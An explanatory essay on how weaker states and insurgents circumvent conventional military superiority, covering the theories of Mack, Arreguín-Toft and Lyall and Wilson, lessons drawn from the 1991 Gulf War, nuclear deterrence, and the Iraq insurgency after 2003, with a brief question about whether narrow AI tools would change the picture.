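# How weaker actors get around conventional military superiority, and whether narrow AI tools would fare differently

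## What it means to get around a stronger military

Conventional superiority is the ability to defeat an opponent's regular forces in open battle without nuclear weapons. A state or armed group that would lose such a battle can avoid it and choose means or aims unlike the stronger side's, so that the stronger side's advantage matters less. Military writers call this an asymmetric response. If it works, the weaker side has circumvented the advantage, making it less useful without matching it. Guerrillas do this by hiding from an army they could not beat in open battle, and a small nuclear power does it by making invasion too dangerous to try.

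A corner shop is in much the same position beside a supermarket. It cannot match the supermarket's prices, because the supermarket buys in bulk, but it can stay open until midnight. The supermarket's buying power doesn't help it serve a customer who wants milk at eleven, when it is closed. Opening late only keeps the shop in business, though. It doesn't close the supermarket, and the shop will be in trouble again if the supermarket decides that the late trade justifies a night shift.

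A weaker side in a war may survive, inflict heavy losses on its opponent, or get what it fought for, and one of these can happen without the others. Anyone counting how often weaker sides win has to decide which of these outcomes is a victory, and much of the scholarly disagreement depends on that decision.

### Less at stake, less resolve

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), the political scientist Andrew Mack gave the first general explanation of why strong states lose to weak opponents. He started with the puzzling case of Indochina, which France had held for more than sixty years with a locally based army of fifteen thousand. After 1946 the Vietnamese took up guerrilla war, and France had nearly two hundred thousand troops there by 1954, when it conceded defeat. The United States then sent half a million and also withdrew. The Vietnamese never came near to matching either power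 in weapons or industry.

An insurgency is organised armed resistance to a government or occupier by people who avoid open battle and live among civilians. Mack's answer starts from the fact that insurgents cannot invade the outside power's homeland, so that power is never fighting for its survival. The war is total for the insurgents, but the government in Paris or Washington has many other claims on its money and attention, and full mobilisation is politically impossible. Even at the peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up about a quarter of one per cent of the American population.

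The insurgents kill soldiers and destroy equipment, which does little to the outside power's total strength. But the losses bring higher taxes, conscription and inflation, and the people who bear these cannot see what they are for. Opposition grows, and the dispute over the war does further harm at home. Eventually, this opposition prevents the government from using the army it still has. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the Vietnamese destroyed about 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina, which was enough to end the French government's ability to continue the war. The Tet offensive of 1968 was a military failure for the Vietnamese communists by the American body count, but after it Washington for the first time refused its generals the extra troops they requested.

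The occupier also faces a dilemma on the ground, an idea Mack took from Mao Zedong. Spreading troops out to control territory makes them easy to attack, while gathering them together leaves the rest of the country unguarded. Sending more troops fixes both problems but worsens the one at home.

All of this depends on the insurgents surviving as a fighting force. Mack quoted Henry Kissinger's line that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose," and insisted that the insurgents' first task is to refuse to fight on the enemy's terms.

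Mack knew of cases that did not fit his argument. The Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968, quickly and without any visible loss of will. He attributed this to how much Moscow thought was at stake for its own security. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that a huge gap in power need not produce a gap in resolve. Writing in 1974, he also thought that Portugal in its African colonies and Britain in Northern Ireland had only to settle when and how to leave. Portugal left Africa within about a year, but Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom.

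### How the two sides' strategies meet

Arreguín-Toft (2001) criticized this weakness in Mack's account in *How the Weak Win Wars*. Powerful states often convince themselves that a small war is vital. Britain reasoned that its empire depended on India, India on the sea route round the Cape, and the Cape on subduing two small Boer republics. American leaders came to treat South Vietnam as a test of their credibility everywhere. Mack's account also does not explain why some of these wars end in weeks and others last a decade, or why weak sides should win more often in one century than in another when the power gap is the same.

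Arreguín-Toft proposed that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies combine. A direct strategy targets the opponent's capacity to fight, in practice its armed forces, while an indirect strategy targets its will. The stronger side, which he assumes is the attacker, can choose direct attack or what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, chiefly by harming civilians. He counts strategic bombing as barbarism if it continues to kill civilians after the evidence shows that it is not working. The weaker side can choose direct defence, using regular forces to try to stop the attack, or guerrilla warfare. Guerrilla warfare requires a sanctuary and a population willing to help, and it leaves the fighters' farms, families and towns in the enemy's hands.

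This gives four combinations. The Vietnam War contained all of them, with results that Arreguín-Toft reads as fitting his predictions.

| Stronger side | Weaker side | Predicted winner | In Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Stronger, quickly | Battles between regular units, 1965–69: the North lost |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla warfare | Weaker | Search-and-destroy missions against guerrillas: the US lost |
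| Barbarism | Direct defence | Weaker | Rolling Thunder bombing of the North, 1965–68: the US lost |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Stronger | Phoenix programme to kill guerrilla leaders: the US won |

When the two sides' approaches match, the stronger side's power directly determines the result. When they differ, the stronger side misdirects its power and the war drags on. The delay hurts the stronger side because leaders who expected to crush a tiny opponent must escalate or look incompetent, and either way the pressure at home that Mack described begins to build. Arreguín-Toft therefore keeps Mack's mechanism but confines it to wars that last longer than the stronger side expected. Wars with matching approaches lasted 2.69 years on average, and wars with opposite approaches lasted 4.86.

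Both sides also adapt during a war. After heavy losses in open battle, North Vietnamese units adopted a countermeasure, a specific change in equipment or behaviour that makes one weapon or sensor less effective. They moved in so quickly and so close to American troops that the Americans could not call in aircraft or artillery without hitting their own men. Hanoi also made a much larger change by shifting resources into the guerrilla war, which it could do because it had both conventional and guerrilla forces ready.

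Arreguín-Toft does not recommend the approach in the bottom row of the table. French forces used torture to break the rebel network in Algiers in 1957. When the torture became public, it turned opinion in France against the war and strengthened Algerian resistance, and France gave up Algeria within five years.

### What the numbers show

To test the theory, Arreguín-Toft combined the wars in the Correlates of War dataset, a standard academic catalogue of modern wars, with some from histories of guerrilla fighting. His article lists 197 wars between 1800 and 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because large states have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. The ratio for the United States against North Vietnam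 is 49 to 1.

He later extended the data to 2003 for a book with the same main title. Adrien Schu reproduced the book's figures in a critical reading note from the French Ministry of Defence, *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict*.

| Period | Wars | Won by stronger side | Won by weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
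| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

The strategies matter as well. In the book's data the stronger side won 76.8 per cent of the 151 wars with matching approaches and only 36.4 per cent of the 22 with opposite approaches. (In the 2001 article the weaker side's share of the opposite-approach wars was 63 per cent, practically the same.)

That is a large difference, but 22 wars is a small group. On these figures, weaker sides won about 49 wars in all, and about 35 of those wins came in wars where the approaches matched and the stronger side should have won. Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, two of the most famous guerrilla victories, are both among those 35, presumably because the French and Soviet armies answered guerrilla war with barbarism. Arreguín-Toft codes Vietnam inconsistently, as an opposite-approach war in a footnote and as a matching one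 in the appendix.

The theory does not explain much of the trend either. Opposite-approach wars rose by about 16 points, from 5.9 per cent of the total in the first half-century to 22.2 per cent in the last. Weaker sides win these wars about 40 points more often than same-approach wars, so the change in strategies accounts for only six or seven points of the 39-point rise in their share of victories. The French Ministry of Defence note makes the same objection using same-approach wars. The weaker side's share of victories in those wars rose from 7 per cent in 1800–1849 to 32 per cent after 1950, so something other than the choice of strategy was helping weaker sides.

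Schu also objects to Arreguín-Toft's account of Vietnam. Arreguín-Toft accepts that the United States had won the military contest by 1969. If it then lost the war because it was unwilling to keep fighting, the deciding factor seems to have been will, as Mack's theory already held.

### Who counts as strong, and what counts as winning

Population multiplied by troop numbers does not measure how well an army fights. The appendix lists the Six-Day War of 1967 as a defeat for the strong side, which only makes sense if Israel was counted as the weak one. It lists the Second Opium War the same way, so the British and French forces that marched into Beijing in 1860 must have been counted as weaker than China. In both wars the supposedly weak side had the better army and won in open battle. By the definition at the top of this section, it held the conventional superiority and had nothing to get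 around. Such cases inflate the count of weak-side victories in the matching-approach column, so part of the theory's trouble there may come from the way strength is measured.

Arreguín-Toft's coding of victory also favors the weaker side, because it counts every stalemate and every unfinished war as a loss for the stronger side. Korea in 1950–53, which ended roughly where it began, is therefore coded as a defeat for the stronger side. A stalemate may be a success for a state that only wanted to survive, but it is a different success from taking the enemy's capital. The coding also depends on the date at which counting stops. The publisher's summary of his book *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) gives Afghanistan in 2002 as an example of a war that the United States won in a few months, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

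The data also leave out many disputes, because a conflict is counted only if it killed about a thousand people a year in battle. Czechoslovakia in 1968 is missing, although the stronger side got everything it wanted, and so is every small state that gave way to a threat. These omissions make weak sides look more successful than they were. Other omissions hide weak states' successes. If a strong state decides that attacking a weak one is not worth it, the weak state has done as well as it could, but no dataset of wars will record it. Cases where nuclear deterrence worked, meaning that the threat of nuclear retaliation prevented an attack, are missing for the same reason. A win rate of 51 per cent therefore describes the wars that were fought, not a weak state's odds of getting its way.

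### Armies that cannot tell who the enemy is

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, thought that Arreguín-Toft had pooled wars too different to share one explanation. They collected 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, all wars in which the weaker side fought as guerrillas, and found a starker pattern than he had. Great powers defeated insurgents in nearly 81 per cent of cases before the First World War and in 40 per cent afterwards. The success rate of other states fell from 80 per cent to 33 per cent. Lyall and Wilson admit that their list of nineteenth-century wars is incomplete, especially for wars in which an army wiped out both the rebels and their society, but adding those wars would make the decline steeper.

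Guerrilla war failed four times out of five for a century and then began to succeed more often. The weaker side's choice of strategy cannot explain the change, because every weaker side in this sample fought a guerrilla war.

Lyall and Wilson's explanation is mechanisation. Until the First World War, an army got most of its food and fodder from the people around it, by purchase, requisition or theft. Soldiers who did this every day learned the local language, the local feuds and who was related to whom. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from home and passes through villages in vehicles. The resulting "information starvation", as they call it, leads it to punish the wrong people and make new enemies. In their data, having more vehicles per soldier, being an occupier and facing insurgents with foreign support were each associated with losing more often. Rough terrain made no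 detectable difference, although many people assume it protects guerrillas.

Arreguín-Toft could reply that nineteenth-century armies met guerrillas with barbarism, so the two sides' approaches matched and the stronger side won, as his theory predicts. Lyall and Wilson agree that those armies were often brutal, but they think it mattered more that the soldiers knew whom to target.

The argument is weakest on timing, because trucks and tanks arrived in the same decades as mass nationalism, and after 1945 colonies became less profitable and harder to justify publicly. Most of Mack's examples are colonial wars, and a government that no longer much wants a colony will lose it with any kind of army. Lyall and Wilson tried to address this by testing within each era as well as across eras. If mechanised armies cannot tell fighters from bystanders, they should also kill more bystanders, but Mehrl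 (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, found no relation between mechanisation and civilian deaths from 1989 to 2016. This does not refute the theory, since Mehrl counted deaths rather than lost wars, but it leaves one step in the argument without support.

The decline seems well supported, since two datasets built on different rules both show it. Its cause is still unsettled. An essay from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences suggests that the trend has continued since 1998, though it gives no count.

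### Five routes

Weaker sides since 1991 have used five main routes around a stronger military, usually more than one at a time.

1. Avoid battle. Forces disperse, hide, dig in or mix with civilians, so that the stronger army has little to hit. This buys survival and time, and seldom anything more by itself.
2. Raise the cost of winning. The stronger side can still prevail, but only at a price in lives, money or years that the prize does not justify. The cost need not fall on soldiers. The Swedish essay points out that a weak actor need not close a trade route to do harm, because shippers and insurers react as soon as the route becomes unreliable.
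3. Threaten unacceptable retaliation. Nuclear weapons are the main instrument. They work best for a state with a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike.
4. Stay below the threshold of open war, the level of attack at which the victim or its allies would respond with regular military force. Hybrid warfare, the combined use of regular force, irregular fighters, sabotage, cyberattack and propaganda, often has a deniable part that exploits this threshold.
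5. Work on the opponent's politics. In Mack's wars, division at home was mostly a result of the fighting. Political warfare aims at it directly, using means short of war such as propaganda, subversion and covert funding to change another state's politics or policy.

Mack and Arreguín-Toft wrote almost entirely about the first two and the pressure at home that follows from them. Their win rates are a poor guide to the third and fourth, where success often means no war takes place.

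### Why the question comes up for AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has proposed that governments block the development of AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and confine AI to tools. A narrow AI tool is a system that people direct and that is built for one bounded task. It is superhuman if it does that task better than any person. The proposal is mainly about keeping humans in control of AI, and it doesn't settle what some humans might do to others with the tools. A state with the best tools for finding submarines, planning air strikes and breaking into networks might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Some writers expect a lead in AI to be militarily decisive.

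A set of superhuman tools resembles conventional superiority in that it is overwhelming at certain tasks, but an opponent may be able to shift the contest to others. How well that would work depends partly on which of the explanations above is right. If strong armies lose because they cannot tell fighters from civilians, a tool that could do so would remove what has protected insurgents for a century. If they lose because the public at home will not accept the sacrifices of a war it does not need, better identification would help much less, although machines that spared the stronger side's soldiers would make the war easier to continue.

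## What other states learned from the 1991 Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition of 39 nations drove it out early in 1991. Iraq had accepted open battle against overwhelming conventional superiority. Militaries around the world studied the result, and some writers now use it as an analogy for what a lead in AI might do.

The coalition bombed for about 40 days and then won the ground war in 100 hours. 240 of its 795,000 troops died. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) calculated that this loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War, itself a famously one-sided victory. The best published forecast overestimated coalition losses by a factor of three, and some official forecasts reportedly did so by a factor of more than 200.

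Estimates of Iraqi military deaths run from a few thousand to about 100,000, and nobody made a reliable count. The equipment losses are clearer. Biddle, using a survey that the US Air Force commissioned, reports that bombing destroyed about 48 per cent of the Iraqi tanks in and around Kuwait and nearly 60 per cent of the artillery, though Malkasian, in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, gives only 20 per cent for tanks. The main American armoured force, VII Corps, then destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks on the ground. It lost at most 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, and 47 soldiers.

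### What the coalition had

Cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, broke up Iraq's air defences and command posts in the first days. After that the coalition could bomb almost freely. Much of the bombing was far more accurate than in earlier wars. *The Long Shadow of the Gulf War* (Lissner, 2016) cites the air force survey's finding that flights with precision weapons hit more than ten times as many targets as flights with unguided bombs.

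Satellite navigation mattered because the desert had few landmarks. Major General Paul Johnson, who flew attack aircraft in the war, described the opening raid in The National Interest's *The War America's Enemies Study That Changed Everything* (2017). Two helicopters with satellite receivers led Apache attack helicopters, which had none, to the Iraqi early-warning radars. The Apaches destroyed the radars, which opened a corridor for the bombers. Satellite-guided bombs did not exist yet, and most guided bombs followed a laser spot. Airborne radar could also follow vehicles at night, as the Iraqis discovered when they tried to move on the Saudi town of Khafji.

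Finally, the coalition's soldiers were very skilled. At the battle of 73 Easting, named after a map line, American crews fighting in a sandstorm hit with 85 per cent of their shots at ranges of up to 2,000 metres. One troop of 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles destroyed 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes.

### New weapons or Iraqi mistakes?

Many American officials and analysts concluded that they had seen a "revolution in military affairs". They expected long-range precision strikes and better information to decide future wars, with ground armies doing little more than scouting. Admiral Bill Owens, then the second most senior officer in the US military, held that the new technology made American victory "inevitable".

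Biddle thought technology alone could not explain the losses. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back. The US Marines attacked with 1960s tanks that lacked the army's thermal sights and modern armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the army did. At the US Army's training centre in California, units with the most modern American tanks almost always lost mock battles to a highly practised opponent using simulated Soviet tanks.

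Poor Iraqi training alone could not explain the result either, since Israel's opponents in 1967 were arguably just as outclassed and still inflicted ten times the losses. Biddle argued that the new weapons made mistakes far more damaging. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles did not stop shells, and on a flat plain the Americans could use them to aim. The Guard's forward observation posts also failed to warn of the attack. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles and run for shelter at the first explosion, so many tanks were empty when the Americans arrived.

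Biddle tested this with computer simulations of 73 Easting that changed one or two conditions at a time. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Change from the real battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis have warning and dig in properly | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in but have no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis have warning but do not dig in | about 2 |
| US lacks thermal sights | 16 |
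| US lacks thermal sights and Iraqis have warning | 39 |
| US lacks thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
| US force arrives strung out | more than 25 |

American crews could see through the sandstorm with thermal sights, but they could not find a tank hidden below ground level. A properly dug-in Iraqi crew could wait until the Americans were close enough for both sides to see each other.

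These are simulations of a single battle, and the second row represents a more skilled Iraqi force than it seems to. The software gave every soldier American levels of skill except where the analysts introduced an error, so removing both errors produced something like an American army with Iraqi equipment.

Several analysts disputed Biddle's account. Daryl Press, a political scientist, argued that either the technology or the skill would have been enough on its own. He pointed to Burqan, where lightly equipped Marines repelled an Iraqi attack without losses, and to Wadi al-Batin, where he thought American armour had made Iraqi skill irrelevant. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan had the easier job of defending. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks fired at point-blank range and scored no more than 11 hits, but they still destroyed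 four of the best American tanks, so the armour was not impenetrable.

Biddle also replied that Press had explained the wrong thing, since almost everyone had expected the coalition to win and the puzzle was how few people it lost. That seems fair, but it also limits what a weaker state can learn from Biddle's theory. A more skilful Iraqi army would have killed many more coalition soldiers but probably would not have kept Kuwait.

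The two views imply different results against later opponents. If the weapons were decisive, any regular army without them should lose quickly and inflict few losses, however well it fights. If Biddle is right, results should vary much more with skill. Armies as clumsy as Iraq's will do as badly as Iraq did, even without a desert, while skilled ones will inflict heavy losses with older equipment. The 2003 invasion of Iraq does not settle the question. American losses were again very low, at about one death per 2,500 personnel by Malkasian's figures, but the Iraqi army was no better than before, so this result fits both views.

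Either way, most weak states are safer avoiding a conventional battle with a fully equipped attacker. In the simulations, correcting only one of the two Iraqi mistakes against such an attacker achieved almost nothing, and few armies can correct both. According to Malkasian, the British strategist Lawrence Freedman warned in 1998 that weaker powers would avoid such battles and instead play for time, inflict pain and try to influence American politics.

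### What hostile governments concluded

The Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, commissioned studies of how more than twenty countries had reacted to the war. *Why the Gulf War Still Matters* (Garrity, 1993) brings their findings together. No country planned to match the United States across the full range of new technology. Most picked out a few items they could afford, such as night-vision equipment or precision weapons. Foreign officers also noticed that the coalition had trouble finding mobile missile launchers, seeing through decoys and flying in poor weather.

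Governments hostile to Washington spent surprisingly little effort on working out how to fight it. They worried more about their neighbours and their own populations, and hoped to avoid provoking an American attack. Garrity compares Saddam Hussein to a bank robber and Syria's Hafez al-Assad to a man who runs protection rackets. Assad took control of Lebanon gradually, and Washington eventually acquiesced.

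Serbia's approach is the best documented, because the Yugoslav army published studies of the Gulf War in its own journal. These studies concluded in 1991 that outsiders would intervene only if the United States led them and they had a material interest, such as oil. When intervention in Bosnia began to look likelier in 1992, Belgrade hid its military role and described the war as ethnic chaos in which foreign troops would get stuck. It made concessions when the danger of intervention seemed greatest and dropped them when the danger passed. This worked for a while, but outsiders became more willing to intervene, and Serbia had no good response when they did. American air strikes helped to turn the war in Bosnia in the mid-1990s, and in 1999 a longer air campaign forced Serbia to give way over Kosovo.

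If war did come, Garrity expected a hostile state to aim for its regime's survival. It would protect its leaders from the first air strikes, give the Americans reasons not to march on the capital, and try to turn the American public against the war through casualties, delay and pictures of dead civilians. Foreign specialists tended to think Saddam's idea was roughly right but badly carried out.

Saddam's survival, which Iraqi officials called a victory, is poor evidence for his strategy, because the coalition had not set out to remove him. According to War on the Rocks, the White House wanted Iraq to leave Kuwait but remain a check on Iran. Saddam kept power, but Iraq lost Kuwait and much of its army, and was then under sanctions and American air patrols until 2003.

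### Sundarji and the bomb

The best-known lesson from the war is "Don't fight the Americans without nuclear weapons." Garrity quoted it from an unnamed retired Indian army chief. Later writers usually attribute it to General Krishnaswamy Sundarji, who led the Indian army from 1986 to 1988. The wording varies, and *Iraq and Its Quest for Nuclear Weapons* (Garamone, 2003) quotes an unnamed Indian general as saying "never" instead of "don't".

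Garrity thought Indian thinking was closer to a different version of the remark, that a state with nuclear weapons may not need to fight the United States at all. The literal version sounds like advice on how to fight it. India had relied on a 1971 treaty with the Soviet Union to keep other powers out of its quarrels with Pakistan. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a nuclear arsenal could serve the same purpose. Some Indians also believed that the West would have reacted quite differently to the invasion of Kuwait if Saddam had already had the bomb.

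Sundarji's own writing was mostly about India's neighbours. Michael Krepon's *K. Sundarji and India's Bomb* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) includes extracts from a 1996 essay in which Sundarji argued that more weapons are always better for fighting a war, but that for deterrence "more is not better if less is adequate." He wanted a small arsenal and a promise never to use it first. He even welcomed a Pakistani bomb, because it would make Pakistan feel secure.

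A small nuclear arsenal is enough only if it can survive a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used. Sundarji called the idea of a successful counterforce strike a think-tank myth. If he was right, nuclear weapons are a fairly cheap way around conventional superiority, since the weaker side doesn't have to match the stronger in anything. The dangerous time is before the weapons exist because, as Garrity pointed out, a nuclear programme may attract the attack it is supposed to prevent. India tested its weapons in 1998, and North Korea later drew its own lesson from Iraq.

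### *Unrestricted Warfare*

In February 1999 two colonels in the Chinese air force, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, published *Unrestricted Warfare*. According to U.S. Embassy Beijing's *PLA Colonels on "Unrestricted Warfare"*, the publisher belonged to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The colonels were struck by how little the United States had been able to repeat its 1991 success, for example in Somalia. According to RSIS's *Unrestricted Warfare And Chinese Military Strategy* (2002), their main argument is that the actors in future wars will increasingly be non-state groups that use non-military means and care little for rules. The book's examples include hackers, currency speculators and terrorists. If the colonels are right, superiority in battle would give an army an advantage in a shrinking part of the conflict.

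A 2002 English edition carried the misleading subtitle *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*. The translators at the U.S. Embassy in Beijing found the book very abstract, with no concrete proposals for strategy or for reorganising the Chinese military. They thought Chinese officers liked it because it offered hope to a weaker force.

China mostly responded differently. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) reports that the main lesson in PLA documents on the war was that the services must fight together, an idea based on the American notion of a revolution in military affairs. China then spent heavily on air defences and long-range missiles to keep American forces at a distance. Malkasian writes that these systems are generally thought good enough to defeat an air campaign like that of 1991. This response is partly asymmetric, because China need not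 match every American aircraft or carrier, but it is also a conventional build-up that few other states could afford.

Some Chinese policy resembles the colonels' book. In 2003 the PLA formally adopted "three warfares", meaning the use of public opinion, psychological pressure and legal argument against an opponent. The resemblance does not show that the book led to the policy, and China pursued these methods alongside the missiles.

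### The uprisings of 1991

Iraqis did not begin an insurgency against the coalition in 1991, because the coalition did not occupy Iraq. Its troops held part of the southern desert for some weeks and then left. Other coalition troops entered the north to protect Kurds from the Iraqi government.

That March, Shia Muslims in the south and Kurds in the north rebelled against Saddam, and the army that had just collapsed in front of the coalition crushed both uprisings. A U.S. Air Force history gives an estimate of 20,000 Shia killed, including women and children. Tens of thousands of Kurds fled into the mountains of Turkey, where many died of exposure. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, had agreed at the ceasefire talks to let Iraq fly armed helicopters, and critics have blamed him for the outcome. He answered that the helicopters made little difference, since Saddam still had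 the tanks and artillery of 24 divisions that had not fought in the war.

Saddam took the uprisings as a warning. In the mid-1990s his regime created the Fedayeen Saddam, a lightly armed force under his son Uday. The force's main job was to put down any new rebellion before it spread, and it kept men and weapons in the towns of the south, where the regime expected trouble.

The American invasion route in 2003 ran past those same towns. Fedayeen fighters, often in civilian clothes and pickup trucks, attacked supply convoys at Nasiriyah, Samawah and Najaf. American commanders had prepared mainly to fight the Republican Guard and had to divert troops to protect their supply lines. Saddam had built the Fedayeen to use against his own people, but they gave the invaders more trouble than much of his regular army did. They delayed the invasion only briefly, and many of them died charging armoured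 vehicles. Baghdad fell within three weeks, and the much longer resistance began under the occupation.

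## The insurgency in Iraq after 2003

American and British forces invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad on 9 April. About 140 American troops had died when President George W. Bush announced on 1 May that major combat was over. By the time the last units left in December 2011, the total was almost 4,500, so about 97 per cent of the deaths came after the announcement.

The United States had planned to bring most of its troops home quickly. Instead, it kept an average of 135,000 to 140,000 in Iraq until early 2007, according to Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro in *Testing the Surge* (2012), and then sent more. Army Times' *Wars in Iraq and Syria cost half a million lives, nearly $3T* (2023) reports an estimate of the cost of both wars that includes decades of future care for veterans.

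Far more Iraqis died. Iraq Body Count, which uses press, hospital and morgue records, has counted between 180,000 and 210,000 civilian deaths since 2003. A survey of 2,000 households, published in 2013, estimated more than 400,000 excess deaths by 2011. Excess deaths include people who died because hospitals or water supplies failed, so the two figures measure different things.

Several groups fought the occupation, and some of them hated each other. Sunni Arabs, a minority that had held most of the power under Saddam Hussein, lost it in 2003. The occupation authority then dissolved the army and sacked senior members of Saddam's party. Some Sunnis joined nationalist guerrilla groups, alongside survivors of Saddam's irregular forces. Others joined al-Qaeda in Iraq, a jihadist group that also attacked the country's Shia majority. Shia militias fought the Americans too, and the largest, Jaish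 al-Mahdi, followed the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr. After al-Qaeda bombed a Shia shrine at Samarra in February 2006, Sunnis and Shias fought a civil war in Baghdad, where American troops were fighting groups on both sides.

### Few targets

The American army could still destroy any armoured force in the region, but the insurgents had no armoured force or front line, and they seldom gathered in groups large enough to be worth bombing. A man could help lay an ambush at night and open his shop in the morning. When insurgents did defend a city, at Fallujah in November 2004, American troops took it within weeks and by most estimates killed more than a thousand of them. Insurgents usually chose the time and place of an attack and ended it within minutes.

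Government Executive (2007) described how insurgent cells in Baghdad funded and prepared bombings. A cell that was short of money kidnapped someone and typically demanded $15,000 to $20,000. It used the ransom to prepare bombs in the countryside for about a week, while other members watched American patrols to learn their habits. The cell then moved the bombs to safe houses in the city, and about ten days of heavy attacks followed. American soldiers who heard that a family had paid a ransom knew roughly when to expect attacks, but not where.

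Until 2007 most American units lived on large fortified bases and patrolled in vehicles. This protected the soldiers but cut them off from local information, much as Lyall and Wilson would predict. An Iraqi who wanted to inform on a neighbour had trouble doing so unnoticed.

### The contest over roadside bombs

Roadside bombs let insurgents kill soldiers without facing them. They caused more than half of American deaths from enemy action, according to the chairman's opening statement at *Defeating Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs) and Other Asymmetric Threats*, a 2008 hearing of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations. In May 2007, the worst month of that year, the bombs killed 92 of the 126 American troops who died. Iraqis suffered from similar weapons. *Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs) in Iraq and Afghanistan* (Wilson, 2007) lists police stations and markets among the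 targets of car bombs.

The Americans first tried to jam the radio signals that set off many of the bombs. The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm* describes the early attempts, which began in Afghanistan. By late 2002 the US Navy had a jammer called Acorn that drowned out a set of frequencies, and the bombers switched to others. The army then adapted a device called Warlock Green, which exploded bombs early, but the bombers soon got around that too. According to military briefings obtained by The Washington Times (2005), where jamming worked, insurgents quickly went back to wired triggers, which jammers cannot affect.

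The U.S. Army's *Rethinking IED Strategies* points out that distance protects the person who sets off a bomb and makes it easier to get away. A wire limits that distance, so by pushing insurgents to use wire, the jammers made bombing more dangerous for them even where it continued. But radio triggers still accounted for 70 per cent of the bombs in some areas in early 2006, according to extracts in Small Wars Journal from a Washington Post series by Rick Atkinson. American officers in Baghdad kept a huge list of the frequencies in use, which they called the Mother of All Spreadsheets.

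The insurgents did very little research of their own. They bought consumer electronics, which companies competing for ordinary customers kept making cheaper, smaller and more reliable. The insurgents could make a change by buying a different product, but the Americans had to design, test, build and ship a countermeasure to it.

Armour was the other main response to roadside bombs. On 3 August 2005 a bomb exploded under a 26-ton armoured personnel carrier near Haditha and killed 14 marines. Atkinson (2007), in *You can't armor your way out of this problem*, calls it the deadliest roadside bomb American troops had faced in Iraq. Analysts in Baghdad and Washington realised that a deeply buried bomb could destroy any combat vehicle the United States owned.

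The Pentagon bought heavier vehicles anyway, probably rightly, since most bombs were not that big. By mid-2008 it had sent about 7,000 of a new type that could survive much larger blasts than an armoured Humvee. Microwave Journal's *Road Hazards* (2008) gives the Pentagon's figures for American deaths from roadside bombs, which fell from 92 in May 2007 to 11 in May 2008. Officials credited the vehicles, along with better intelligence, better training and more help from Iraqis. The vehicles cannot explain the whole drop, because a stronger vehicle protects the people inside but doesn't reduce the number of attacks, and insurgent attacks of every kind fell steeply over the same period.

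The Pentagon office in charge of defeating the bombs had received about $6 billion by July 2007, and the White House had requested another $4.5 billion, according to Nextgov's *The hidden killers* (2007). The armoured vehicles had a separate budget, which eventually reached tens of billions of dollars for Iraq and Afghanistan together. Some of the bomb office's money went to projects that duplicated others or didn't work. The Center for Public Integrity's *JIEDDO* mentions a device that was supposed to destroy buried bombs with artificial lightning. "We just threw money and technology at the problem," said Dan Goure, a former defence official.

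Atkinson (2007), in *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces*, reports that as early as 2003 some officers wanted to move the effort "left of boom", meaning before the explosion, by breaking up the cells that built and placed the bombs. Drones could help by watching the roads, but to find a cell's paymaster or workshop, the Americans needed names and addresses from Iraqis.

### The surge and the Awakening

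According to a history from the U.S. Army Center of Military History, General George Casey, the American commander in Iraq, concluded at the end of 2006 that "we are failing to achieve objectives" in security, government and the economy. In January 2007 Bush announced he was sending about 30,000 more troops under a new commander, General David Petraeus. Petraeus moved soldiers out of big bases into small posts in towns, had them patrol on foot and told them to protect civilians. People call the reinforcements and the new methods together "the surge".

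Sunni tribes in Anbar, the province west of Baghdad, turned against al-Qaeda in the autumn of 2006. Their movement, the Anbar Awakening, spread across central Iraq during 2007. The Americans paid each member $300 a month to guard his own area and called the new units the Sons of Iraq. By the end of the year they had 100,000 members, many of whom had been fighting the Americans a few months earlier.

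Violence fell sharply, as the figures in Biddle and colleagues show.

| Period | US military deaths per month | Civilian deaths per month |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2006 | almost 100 | about 2,000 |
| May 2007 | 126 | more than 1,700 |
| December 2007 | 23 | about 500 |
| June 2008 to June 2011 | fewer than 11 | about 200 |

The cause of the decline in violence became an issue in the 2008 presidential election. John McCain's campaign credited the surge, and Barack Obama's credited the Awakening. Biddle and colleagues concluded that the decline required both.

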